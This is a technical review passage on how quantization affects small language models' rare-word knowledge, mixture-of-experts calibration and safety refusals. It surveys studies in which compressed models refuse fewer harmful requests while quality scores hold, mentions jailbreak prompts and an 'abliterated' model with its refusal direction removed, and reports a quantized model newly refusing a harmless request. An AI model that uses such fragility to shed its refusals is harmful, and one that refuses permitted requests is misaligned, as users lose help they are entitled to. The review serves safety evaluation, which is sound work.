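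The smaller models often still used the given word but could no longer define it correctly. At the lowest precision, Granite 4.0-H-1B used the word 89 percent of the time, down from 91, but its correct definitions fell from 84 to 48 percent. At 16 bits, it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At the lowest precision, it wrote that "dirge" wasn't an official English word, then wrote a fluent sentence about taking a dirge through Europe.

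Defining a word is harder than repeating it, so difficulty rather than rarity might explain the gap between the tasks. To check, Singh and colleagues also had 11 of the models define 100 common words.

| Model at about 2.6 bits | Change in correct definitions, rare words | Change in correct definitions, common words |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | −41.8% | +3.9% |
| Granite 4.0-H-1B | −43.6% | −12.0% |
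| LFM2.5-1.2B | −49.0% | −7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.1% | −29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −66.6% | −36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −14.1% | +3.7% |

Within the rare set, models lost the rarest words most often. Of the words that Granite 4.0-H-1B had defined correctly at 16 bits, it lost 57 percent of the rarest third and 37 percent of the least rare third. This trend was significant in six of the seven models under 2 billion weights that had a 2.6-bit version.

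The effect depended strongly on model size and precision. Apart from three builds that broke completely at 2.6 bits, most models above about 3 billion weights kept at least 85 percent of their rare-word definitions. At Q4_K_M, which many people use by default, none of the main models with a billion or more weights had a significant loss. Most of the rare-word damage occurred at compression levels that few people choose for serious work, although some people run small models at low precision on phones and old laptops.

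Perplexity poorly predicted how many definitions a model lost. It rose by similar amounts in Granite 4.0-H-1B (47.6 percent) and Qwen2.5 7B (44.7 percent), but Granite lost 43.6 percent of its definitions and Qwen only 3.6 percent.

Singh and colleagues try to reconcile their result with Duan's by suggesting that a definition depends on several features at once. Suppose a definition needs ten features, and each has a 95 percent chance of working after rounding. If the failures are independent, the definition succeeds only about 60 percent of the time, although almost every feature has survived. By this reasoning, counting surviving features would understate the damage to any behavior that combines many of them. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they didn't look inside the models.

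### What rare words have in common with refusals

Singh and colleagues see their result as extending work by Hooker and colleagues (2019) on image classifiers. In that work, pruned and quantized classifiers were about as accurate overall as the originals but gave quite different answers on a narrow set of underrepresented images. The finding drew attention to the possibility that compression preserves performance on common cases by sacrificing it on rare ones. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence that heavy quantization disproportionately harms machine translation into less common languages.

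A word or a kind of image can be rare in the data a model learned from, in the calibration text, or in both. Singh and colleagues suggest that because a model sees a rare word only a few times in training, it may store the meaning with little redundancy, and any rounding can then destroy it. This explanation doesn't depend on calibration, and the study wasn't designed to isolate calibration's effect. At the lowest precision, two publishers' versions of Llama 3.2 1B lost 61.1 and 43.6 percent of their definitions. Their calibration may have differed, but so may other settings, and the two versions already gave different definitions at 16 bits.

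Refusal is probably rare in Wikipedia passages, but developers use many examples to train models to refuse. If that training creates redundancy, refusal could survive quantization much better than the meaning of a rare word like "pusillanimous". Chat models start most refusals of blatantly harmful requests with the same few words, which suggests that refusal has a wide margin over compliance in those cases. Definitions of rare words seem more like borderline requests, where the margin is narrow.

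The comparison suggests how safety behavior could fail without obvious signs. Small models kept producing a word in fluent sentences after losing its meaning. A quantized model might likewise keep the polite phrases of a refusal while getting worse at recognizing which requests to refuse.

### Experts that calibration barely reaches

Rarity affects calibration more directly in mixture-of-experts models. These replace one large block of weights in a layer with many smaller blocks, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router gives every expert a score and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is the weighted sum

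$$y=\sum_{i\in K} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where K is the set of chosen experts, E_i(x) is an expert's output and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it. Some designs add shared experts that process every token. The purpose is to store a lot of knowledge without using all of it for every token. One Qwen model, for example, stores 14 billion weights but uses only 2.7 billion at a time, according to Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MoEQuant*.

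A calibrated method such as GPTQ quantizes each expert using only the tokens routed to it, and some experts receive far more tokens than others. *Any-Rate* (2026) reports token counts for a model with 48 layers of 128 experts, where 8 experts in each layer process each token. With 262,000 calibration tokens, the mean per expert was about 16,000 and the median about 8,000. Of the 6,144 experts, 970 received fewer than 512 tokens, and one received none.

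With so few tokens, the matrix H that weights GPTQ's errors has no inverse, which GPTQ needs to compute its adjustments. H is an average of one term, xxᵀ, for each token, and each term covers only one direction in activation space. If an expert has 2,048 input channels and receives 500 tokens, those tokens cover at most 500 independent directions, so uᵀHu is exactly zero for at least 1,548 other independent directions u. Damping makes the calculation possible, but it is the only thing that limits the error in those uncovered directions. *Any-Rate* observes that the quantizer puts the error in exactly those directions.

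Its remedy is much stronger damping for such experts. If an expert received n tokens, with n below 512, it adds 512/n times the average diagonal entry of H, which has the same effect as adding 512 imaginary tokens spread evenly over all directions. With 100 tokens, the addition is 5.12 times the average diagonal entry, compared with 0.01 times in GPTQ's usual damping. For the same contribution to the damped objective, the weight error in a direction missing from the expert's calibration tokens can be about ten times as large as in an average direction under the usual damping, but only about 9 percent larger under the stronger damping. The expert with no tokens gets an identity matrix, which under GPTQ would amount to round-to-nearest.

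This is the situation the calibration argument describes, but a rarely used expert could just as well specialize in Welsh grammar or an obscure programming language as in safety.

### Giving every expert enough text

The simplest response is to collect more text for experts that receive few tokens. *EAQuant* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 128 Wikipedia passages and counts the tokens that reach each expert. It then keeps sampling until every expert has at least twice as many tokens as it would get if routing were even. In one layer of OLMoE-7B, this lowered the average quantization error by 19.4 percent and reduced the error of 56 of the 64 experts.

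The effect on the model's answers was smaller. With weights at 3 bits and activations at 4, balancing alone raised average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests from 63.30 to 63.65 percent for OLMoE and from 62.75 to 62.86 percent for DeepSeek-MoE-16B. With weights at 4 bits, it raised OLMoE's accuracy by 1.1 points, and requiring even more tokens per expert gave a slightly smaller gain. At 3 bits, other parts of the method helped OLMoE more. Smoothing out extreme activations added 2.1 points. Rounding can also send tokens to different experts, however accurately those experts are quantized, and training the quantized router to choose the same experts as the original added 0.9 points.

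Hu and colleagues have the model generate its own calibration text. At each step they consider possible next tokens and keep the sequences that best combine high probability under the model with an even spread of tokens among the experts. They also weight each token's contribution to an expert's H by how strongly the router favors that expert for it. At 4 bits, the two techniques together raised DeepSeekMoE-16B's accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, by more than 10 points. Balancing had a much smaller effect in Fu and colleagues' tests, but the HumanEval gain reflects both techniques, and a small error is more likely to break a program than to change a multiple-choice answer.

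*RTAQ* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing bit-widths. It builds a pool of 1,024 conversations and selects 128 that cover as many experts as possible. An expert already covered t times adds (t+1)^(−1/2) to a conversation's score, so an uncovered expert counts ten times as much as one covered 99 times. According to the paper, an expert that no token reaches has no cost estimate, so the program would choose its bit-width without any evidence.

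Perplexity may not show whether attempts to protect rarely used experts have worked. *QuantaSpike* (2026), which describes a method that encodes activations as spikes, had to skip 7,854 of 18,432 calibration entries for experts because too few tokens reached them. In a small diagnostic test, a more diverse calibration text cut the number to 4,944, but perplexity stayed at 12.254. One possible reason is that the test text rarely reached the neglected experts either. If so, perplexity on ordinary text can't show whether those experts still work.

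Balancing the number of tokens across experts also doesn't guarantee that each expert gets the right kind. An expert could receive 8,000 tokens of Wikipedia but none from the end of a harmful request, where refusal or compliance is determined. Model-generated text has the same limitation unless the generation starts from harmful requests. *RTAQ* uses conversations that are closer to real use and estimates sensitivity only from the assistant's turns, but this would help with safety only if the conversations included refusals.

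### Whether safety depends on seldom-used experts

None of these quantization studies measured refusals or checked which experts handle them. The closest evidence comes from a noise test in which Qi and colleagues found that safety in Qwen3-30B-A3B depends heavily on a small share of the weights, but those weights could belong to parts of the model that every token uses. Checking whether refusals depend on rarely used experts would take little work. A tester could send harmful requests through the model, record which experts process the tokens just before a refusal, and look up how many calibration tokens those experts received.

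Even if refusal did depend on seldom-used experts, calibration might protect it better than in an ordinary model. In the earlier example, a safety direction was active at strength 10 on 1 token in 10,000, which gave it a mean square of 0.01, compared with 1 for an ordinary direction. Suppose a specialized expert processes 1 token in 100, including all the safety tokens. The direction is then active on 1 in 100 of that expert's tokens, and its mean square is 10² / 100 = 1, the same as the ordinary direction's. Each expert has its own H, so tokens sent to other experts don't lower the safety direction's mean square. This helps only if the calibration sample contains some of the safety tokens.

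Mixed precision can cancel that advantage. *RTAQ* adds up the estimated damage from quantizing an expert over all the tokens that reach it, so an expert with few tokens will tend to have a low total. A program working to a size limit would then take bits from that expert and give them to busier ones. A safety expert could therefore have too few bits even if its rounding is well chosen.

Singh and colleagues' rare-word test is some evidence that mixture-of-experts models aren't unusually fragile. It included two, LFM2-8B-A1B and Granite 4.0-H-7B, which use about 1.5 billion and 1 billion weights per token. At about 2.6 bits, LFM2 lost 9.0 percent of its definitions and Granite gained 1.3 percent, though Granite was measured against an 8-bit version. Models without experts and with fewer than 2 billion weights lost 20 to 67 percent at the same precision. The researchers suggest that a model's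 total number of weights, including those that most tokens never use, protects its rare knowledge.

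## What happens to refusal after quantization

Many models refuse harmful requests about as often after 4-bit quantization as before, but some, mostly small ones, lose a large share of their refusals. Two studies from June 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions. Kadadekar found fewer refusals in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions tested. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal found that seven of nine models were no easier to misuse after 4-bit AWQ quantization. Differences in how the researchers counted refusals and ran the models probably explain part of the disagreement, and neither study isolates the effect of calibration.

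Earlier results were mixed too. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) examined GPTQ and AWQ across several models, and *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) cites it as an early study of how quantization can degrade safety. By contrast, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) reports that Belkhiter and colleagues found in 2024 that quantized models became more resistant to complex jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

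### Nine versions that kept their quality but refused less

Kadadekar tested six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights: two from the Llama family, two from Qwen, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. The 51 combinations of model and format were 40 llama.cpp files, 5 AWQ versions and 6 GPTQ versions. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a companion report from the same project, gives more detail. Each version received 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreak prompts, and always chose the most probable next token. Kadadekar compared each version with the 16-bit original, or with an 8-bit copy for the two largest models.

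In nine versions, quality held while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Kadadekar calls these versions "hidden dangers", and the table lists them. The last column comes from the companion report, in which another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals, phrase matching | Change in refusals, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
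| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S (llama.cpp) | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K (llama.cpp) | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |

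In the other four AWQ and GPTQ versions, all of Qwen models, the refusal rate measured by phrase matching fell by 14 to 48 points. Their quality also fell, so a quality check could have caught them.

The large gains in BERTScore are suspicious because rounding removes information from a model, which should rarely raise a quality score by 8 points. Banterhearts suggests that a model that stops refusing scores better because it writes longer and more fluent answers to harmful requests. But Kadadekar calculated the quality scores on a separate set of prompts asking for summaries, code and other ordinary work, so the harmful answers can't have raised them. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose by 27 points for the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. A change that large suggests something besides the rounding differed between the original and the GPTQ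 version, such as the software or the prompt format. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* also warns that quality scores are an unreliable guide to what AWQ and GPTQ versions can do.

The quality scores of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B barely moved, so the evidence that quality can hold while refusal falls doesn't depend on those odd gains. Kadadekar didn't measure perplexity, but Xu and colleagues report that quantizing Mistral 7B's stored activations instead of its weights reduced its refusals by 15.2 percent while raising perplexity by only 3 percent.

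### Counting refusals by phrase or by meaning

The headline drops in refusal come from a program that searched each answer for about 15 stock phrases, so it missed refusals that were worded differently. For Mistral 7B at 8 bits, the program counted refusals to 23.6 percent of the harmful prompts, while the model judge counted 91.3 percent. A drop in Mistral's phrase-matched rate could therefore mean that the model refused less often or that it changed how it worded its refusals.

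Quantization seems to change how models word refusals. Under GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B's most common opening went from "I can't assist with" to "I can't fulfill that". Phi-2 changed more. According to Banterhearts' *Deployment safety notice*, its phrase-matched refusal rate on the 100 plain requests fell from 91 to 1 percent under GPTQ, but the judge still counted 32 percent of its responses as refusals.

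By the judge's count, five of the nine versions in the table still lost more than 20 points, and all five are AWQ or GPTQ. The two llama.cpp versions lost less than 4 points, short of the 10-point minimum in Kadadekar's definition. The evidence of a large loss is therefore good for small AWQ and GPTQ models but weak for llama.cpp formats.

Gemma 3 12B judged the AWQ and GPTQ answers, but Qwen2.5 7B had judged the earlier answers from the two Llama models, including the originals, so Banterhearts describes comparisons between the two judges as approximate. No person checked any of the labels, but Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers as a check. Claude agreed with Gemma on 89.9 percent of them, and Kadadekar reports that the new labels didn't change which versions counted as hidden dangers.

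### Correlations that split between models

Quality and refusal don't rise and fall together in every model, so a tester can't rely on one to predict the other. Kadadekar paired several measures of quality with several of safety, 36 pairs in all, and calculated each pair's correlation across the versions of each model. Every pair was positively correlated in at least one model and negatively correlated in at least one other. BERTScore and refusal, for example, rose and fell together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three.

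This result sounds stronger than it is. Suppose quality and safety were unrelated, so that each model's correlation was equally likely to come out positive or negative. The chance that six models would not all have the same sign is

$$1-2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6=\tfrac{31}{32}\approx 97\%$$

We would then expect about 35 of the 36 pairs to split by chance. The split shows that these quality scores don't reliably track safety across models, but it doesn't show that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another. Each correlation also uses ten or fewer versions of a model. Kadadekar acknowledges that the individual correlations have little statistical power and relies more on the nine hidden dangers.

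### A warning sign in the wording

Models that refused less also tended to refuse in longer and more varied ways. Kadadekar turned this pattern into a screening score based on how the wording of refusals changes after quantization. It uses four features: the share of refusals that begin with the model's most common opening, the share with an opening that no other refusal has, the overall variety of openings, and the average length. The score is

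$$\text{RTSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\varphi_i$$

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the tested versions. The weight wᵢ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with the loss of refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 points, the share of unique openings rose by 40.5 points, and refusals grew by an average of 68 tokens. Its score was 0.43, which Kadadekar classifies as high risk.

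With a cutoff of 0.10, the score marked 23 of 45 quantized versions as low risk. It flagged all nine hidden dangers and a tenth version that narrowly missed the definition. The share of unique openings alone caught nine of the ten, and the change in the phrase-matched refusal rate caught eight. Kadadekar's measurements of the models' internal activity mostly failed to identify the dangerous versions.

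Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same 45 versions, so the score may do worse on new models. It also saves less work than it seems to, because calculating it requires the model's answers to harmful requests, and having a judge count the refusals in those answers takes little more effort. The wording of the answers may be most useful as a check on phrase matching, since a sudden variety of openings is a sign that the list of stock phrases no longer fits the model.

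### Nine models with little average harm

Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less probable token. At 0 it always picks the most probable one. They collected about 2,000 responses for each of 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature, about 322,000 in total, and had six language models judge them.

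At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the easiest model to misuse before quantization. Its rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

Temperature was a larger risk than quantization. At a temperature of 1.0, a measure of how often a model changed its decision on the same request reached 53 percent in the most vulnerable case, even though the average attack success rate often changed only modestly. Combining quantization with a high temperature was rarely worse than the sum of their separate effects.

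A single answer per prompt can mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied only the random seed and the temperature, and found that Llama 3.1 8B's decisions flipped on 5.1 percent of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6 percent at temperature 1.0. If a study compares one answer from the original model with one from the quantized copy at a high temperature, many of the differences will have nothing to do with quantization.

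Prasad and Pal's result is limited evidence against the calibration argument because they used AWQ. They did test GPTQ, the method most likely to fail to preserve a rare safety signal, but only at 8 bits, where rounding errors are small.

### Human judgments

Kharinaev and colleagues wanted prompts hard enough to reveal differences between quantized models. They took an existing collection of safety questions, had GPT-4o score out of 100 how likely a model would be to decline each one on ethical grounds, and discarded those that scored below 50. They then removed poorly worded questions by hand, which left 1,067. Five linguists labeled the answers from four versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

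| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Garbled or repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| "Abliterated", 16 bits | 58.7% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

QUIK rounds much as AWQ does but leaves the most important columns of weights unrounded. QuIP# rounds weights in groups after mixing them with a fixed transformation. Someone had deliberately removed the refusal direction from the "abliterated" version. At 4 bits, the human labels show almost no loss of safety. At 2 bits, unsafe answers nearly doubled, but garbled answers rose ninefold, so the whole model had deteriorated.

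A model judge, which agreed with the linguists on 92 percent of answers, scored more versions of the models. The safest method depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, 93.1 percent of answers were safe before quantization, 93 percent after QUIK and 89.5 percent after AWQ. With Mistral 7B, the share fell from 84.8 percent to 83.1 percent after AWQ and 76.4 percent after QUIK. A later version of the study extended the tests to 66 quantized variants, and some methods that train the model during quantization left it less safe than an uncensored model.

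The abliterated model also shows that multiple-choice safety tests can miss a loss of refusal. It gave unsafe answers five times as often as the original, yet both scored 73.9 percent on SafetyBench. A model can identify the safe answer and still help with a harmful request. The drop in SafetyBench accuracy that Wee and colleagues found under round-to-nearest is therefore weak evidence of whether the model still refused.

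### What *Q-resafe* measured

Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat answered 29.8 percent of harmful requests before quantization and 42.4 percent after 4-bit AWQ, a rise of 12.6 points. Both tests used altered sampling settings, including a temperature of 0.95, which are known to weaken refusals. Without those settings, the original model answered only 0.3 percent. The increase from 0.3 to 42.4 percent is among the most alarming reported, but it combines the effect of the settings with that of quantization. For Gemma 7B, the rate rose from 9.4 to 17.9 percent.

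Even the 12.6-point increase may not come entirely from rounding. The 8-bit version of Llama 2 answered 39.1 percent, a rise of 9.3 points, although 8-bit rounding errors are only about a sixteenth as large as 4-bit ones. If rounding were the only cause, the 8-bit version should have stayed much closer to the original. Random variation at a high temperature or a difference in software could explain some of the increase.

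*Q-resafe* also compared the effects of different example texts on safety, but Chen and colleagues used the examples for fine-tuning, which means they trained the model to produce the answers. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 made with a method called AQLM answered 18.5 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on ten ordinary conversations, and 77.4 percent after fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with answers. This difference doesn't show that calibration text has a large effect on safety, because a model trained to comply with harmful requests will comply more often even without quantization.

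*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separates the effect of quantization from that of the training data. Models went through the same fine-tuning process, including quantization, but trained on answers they had generated themselves. Their safety fell only slightly below that of the original models, far less than after training on new material. The content of the training examples therefore seems to matter much more than the accompanying quantization.

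Calibration in GPTQ and AWQ only measures the activations that the text produces; it doesn't train the model to imitate the text. Chen and colleagues classify AWQ as needing no supporting dataset, although it uses calibration text to choose its scale factors. Their assessment therefore can't show whether calibration on ordinary text harms refusal, or whether including harmful requests in the calibration sample would help or hurt it.

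### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains part of the difference. In Kadadekar's data, the loss of refusals under AWQ, measured by phrase matching, was 62 points in the Llama model with 1.2 billion weights, 23 to 25 points in the models with 1.5 and 3 billion, and 14 to 16 points in the two largest. Prasad and Pal's clear exception also had only 3 billion weights. In models with 7 and 8 billion weights, Kharinaev and colleagues found that AWQ reduced safe answers by 1.7 and 3.6 points.

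The strength of the original safety training is a less convincing explanation. SmolLM3-3B was the weakest of Prasad and Pal's models, but that is only one case. In Kadadekar's study, Llama 3.2 1B refused every harmful prompt before quantization, by the judge's count, and then lost more refusals than any other model. A small model could refuse every prompt while scoring refusal only slightly above answering, and rounding errors could then reverse many of its decisions.

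The measured drop also depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar found a drop of 15.9 points in refusals for Mistral 7B under AWQ, while Kharinaev and colleagues found a drop of 1.7 in safe answers from a Mistral model of the same size. Kadadekar used phrase matching, which missed most of Mistral's refusals even before quantization. Kharinaev and colleagues used a judge and counted a harmless, helpful answer as safe even if the model didn't refuse. The prompts differed too, as more than half of Kadadekar's were jailbreaks, which are more likely than plain requests to produce borderline decisions.

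Some of the remaining disagreement may come from software. If one program adds the special tokens of the chat format and another doesn't, the same model can behave quite differently, because it was trained to refuse in that format. Phi-2's most common opening after GPTQ was "answer 1 research and identify", which looks more like the continuation of a worksheet than a reply to a request. Either rounding or a different prompt format could have caused this.

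### Whether calibration caused the loss

Kadadekar's comparison of formats seems close to a test of the calibration argument, since llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format doesn't need calibration text. The AWQ and GPTQ versions lost many refusals, while the Q4_K_M versions lost almost none by the judge's count. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B refused 99.5 percent of the harmful prompts with Q4_K_M but only 55.7 percent with GPTQ.

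Kadadekar's model cards list the calibration text for some of the quantized files. *Quantization Details*, the card for the AWQ version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lists 128 samples from WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. The cards for the GPTQ versions of Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B each list 128 samples from C4. Both datasets are ordinary text, the kind that would erode refusal if the calibration argument is right. Neither the paper nor the companion report mentions an importance matrix for the llama.cpp files, so those files may have used no calibration text.

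Even if the llama.cpp files used none, they differ from the others in too many ways for the comparison to isolate calibration.

| | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration text | None recorded | WikiText-103 (one card) | C4 (two cards) |
| Average bits per weight | 4.85 | About 4 | About 4 |
| Program that ran the quantized model | Ollama | Transformers | Transformers |
| Program that ran the original | Ollama | Ollama | Ollama |

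The extra bits probably aren't the main reason. Banterhearts lists the llama.cpp format Q3_K_S at about 3.5 bits, fewer than AWQ or GPTQ, yet Llama 3.2 1B quantized to Q3_K_S still refused 96.4 percent of the harmful prompts, as scored by the judge.

The software is a more serious problem. Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, ran the originals and all the llama.cpp files, while Transformers, a library from Hugging Face, ran the AWQ and GPTQ versions. Every comparison between an AWQ or GPTQ version and its original therefore also compares two programs. According to the companion report, the prompts were the same, but two programs can wrap the same prompt in different special tokens. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) lists differences in prompt templates between programs as a safety problem separate from quantization.

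Kadadekar removed this confound for one model in August 2026 by running both copies in Transformers. The AWQ version of Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all 12 of the harmful requests that the original refused. In the main study, the refusal rate scored by the judge had fallen from 91.8 to 75.5 percent, a loss of about 18 percent of the model's refusals. If the same loss applied to the new requests, the AWQ version would still have about a 9 percent chance of refusing all 12. The retest is some evidence that the original figure was too high, but 12 requests are too few to settle it.

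Other settings can matter as much as the calibration text. GPTQ can process a layer's columns in order of their activity on the calibration text, so that it rounds the most active ones before errors have built up. *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-c1sim*, a model card, compares 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B made with the same recipe, with and without a setting of this kind. The version with the setting refused 90.8 percent of the harmful requests and solved 81.4 percent of a set of school math problems, while the version without it refused none and solved 1.2 percent. The version without it was so badly damaged that its loss of refusals isn't evidence about safety in particular. Kadadekar's GPTQ cards don't record which ordering the program used.

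Comparing AWQ with GPTQ avoids some of these confounds, because Kadadekar ran both in Transformers at about the same number of bits. If calibration harms refusal by shifting error into rare directions, GPTQ should do more damage. Measured by phrase matching, GPTQ did more damage in three of the five models with both versions, and AWQ did more in the other two. The gap was large only in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where refusal fell 48 points with GPTQ and 25 with AWQ. These results give the argument little support, and the two versions of that model also used different calibration text and rounding schemes, according to their model cards.

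Prasad and Pal's results count against the broadest form of the argument. If AWQ's calibration were enough to damage refusal, most of their nine models should have become easier to misuse. Calibration may still harm refusal in small models or with GPTQ at 4 bits. Testing this would require comparing closely matched GPTQ and round-to-nearest copies of the same model, running in the same program, which none of these studies did.

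### Comparing refusal with harmless behavior

A large loss of refusals also doesn't show that quantization harms safety more than other rare behavior. Kadadekar checked general ability with MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice exams. Chen and colleagues measured conversation quality, and Kharinaev and colleagues tested factual question answering. These are all common tasks, so none is a good comparison for refusal, which is rarely activated.

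A closer match to refusal would be a chat model's response when someone asks it to summarize an attached document but attaches nothing. A well-trained model points out that the document is missing instead of inventing a summary. Like a refusal, this response depends on recognizing a problem with the request, begins in a few standard ways and would rarely appear in a Wikipedia article, but it has no bearing on safety. If quantization weakened it as much as it weakened refusal, rarity or fragility in general would explain the loss better than anything specific to safety.

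For now, a rough comparison is possible with Singh and colleagues' test of rare words. At about 2.6 bits, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 67 percent of its correct definitions, and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B lost 61 and 44 percent. Kadadekar tested the same two models in Q2_K, a llama.cpp format with about 2.5 bits per weight.

| Model at about 2.5 bits | Refusals lost, phrase matching | Refusals lost, model judge |
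|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59% | 10% |

By phrase matching, these models lost refusals about as readily as the meanings of rare words, but by the judge's count they lost refusals much less readily. The judge may have counted some garbled answers as refusals, and the phrase matcher certainly missed some real ones, so the true loss could be between the two estimates. The files may also have differed between the studies. But neither count suggests that refusal is lost more easily than other rare behavior at this level of compression.

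### New refusals of harmless requests

Quantization can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses requests it used to answer. Most of the studies here can't detect this because they measure only refusals of harmful requests. No model version in Kadadekar's data meets the paper's definition of over-refusal, but that definition counts extra refusals of harmful prompts, which are normally desirable.

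Counting refusals by phrase matching can mislead. In the same data, the judge counted 100 percent of Llama 3.2 3B's answers as refusals both at 16 bits and in Q3_K_S, while phrase matching showed the refusal rate rising from 76.4 to 95.0 percent. Banterhearts describes this rise as a damaged model refusing everything, but the model had probably been refusing all along and had only started using phrases that the matching program recognized.

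Kadadekar's retest of the AWQ version of Qwen2.5 1.5B tested directly for over-refusal with ten acceptable requests that the original model had answered. The judge flagged two of the quantized model's responses as new refusals. A person read both and confirmed one, in which the quantized model declined on legal grounds to explain how to pick a lock, though the original had explained it. The judge had mislabeled the other, an ordinary explanation of how rainbows form. With one confirmed case in ten, the true rate of new refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent.

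Total refusals on the safe requests fell from 18 to 17, so a tester who looked only at the total would have concluded that the quantized model refused slightly less. The same problem could affect Prasad and Pal's finding that attack success stayed level or fell in most models, since a fall could also mean that a model had become more reluctant to answer anything sensitive.

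## Why refusal can fail while its internal direction survives

In the quantized models that researchers have checked, the direction in activation space that controls refusal looks almost unchanged, even though some of them refuse far fewer harmful requests than before. If calibration harmed refusal by neglecting this direction, the direction should look damaged. Incomplete measurements explain part of the mismatch. Refusals could also disappear for several reasons unrelated to how rare they are in calibration text.

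### A direction that hardly moves

Chhabra and Khalili compared refusal directions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after compression. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at least 0.99 after quantization with AWQ or LLM.int8(). LLM.int8() is an 8-bit method that uses no calibration text. After pruning, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. They concluded that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because the refusal direction survives. But they reported attack success rates only for the original and pruned models, so they didn't show that the quantized models kept refusing.

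Their pruning results suggest that this similarity predicts behavior poorly. They pruned each model with Wanda twice, choosing the weights to remove once with ordinary instructions and once with harmful requests paired with refusals. Pruning with the harmful requests left the refusal direction less similar to the original, at 0.35 instead of 0.54 in Llama 2 and 0.73 instead of 0.90 in Llama 3. Yet attack success was lower in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the eighth.

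Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97 in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, including those that lost the most refusals. A companion report, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), lists 0.980 for the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, a rotation of about 11 degrees, and 0.995 for the GPTQ version of Phi-2. By the model judge's count, the refusal rate had fallen by 44 points in the Llama version and 28 points in the Phi-2 version.

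Software could explain some of this mismatch. Only the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in Transformers during the refusal tests, but for the internal measurements, Banterhearts loaded the originals through Transformers too. If a difference in prompt format caused part of the refusal loss, the direction survived because rounding did less harm than it appeared to in the refusal tests.

In the internal measurements on harmful requests, Llama 3.2 1B gave its most probable first token an average probability of only 0.29 before quantization and 0.37 after GPTQ. A chat model that opens most of its answers with "I can't" should give the first word a probability near 1. The measurements may therefore have left out the chat format's special tokens. If so, they describe the model outside the setting where it learned to refuse.

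### What the similarity score can't detect

A perfect similarity score between the refusal directions before and after quantization wouldn't show that refusal still works. The direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so any change that shifts both averages equally cancels out. Suppose the activation along the refusal direction averages 6 on harmful requests and −2 on harmless ones, and the model refuses when this activation exceeds 4. If quantization lowers it by 3 on every request, the averages become 3 and −5. The difference is still 8 and the direction is unchanged, but the model no longer refuses a typical harmful request.

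Averaging also hides errors that vary between requests. If rounding shifts each request's activation by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 100 requests moves by only about 0.05, so the direction looks stable even though individual decisions change. A more useful measurement would project each request's activation onto the original model's refusal direction, before and after quantization, and compare the results with that model's refusal threshold.

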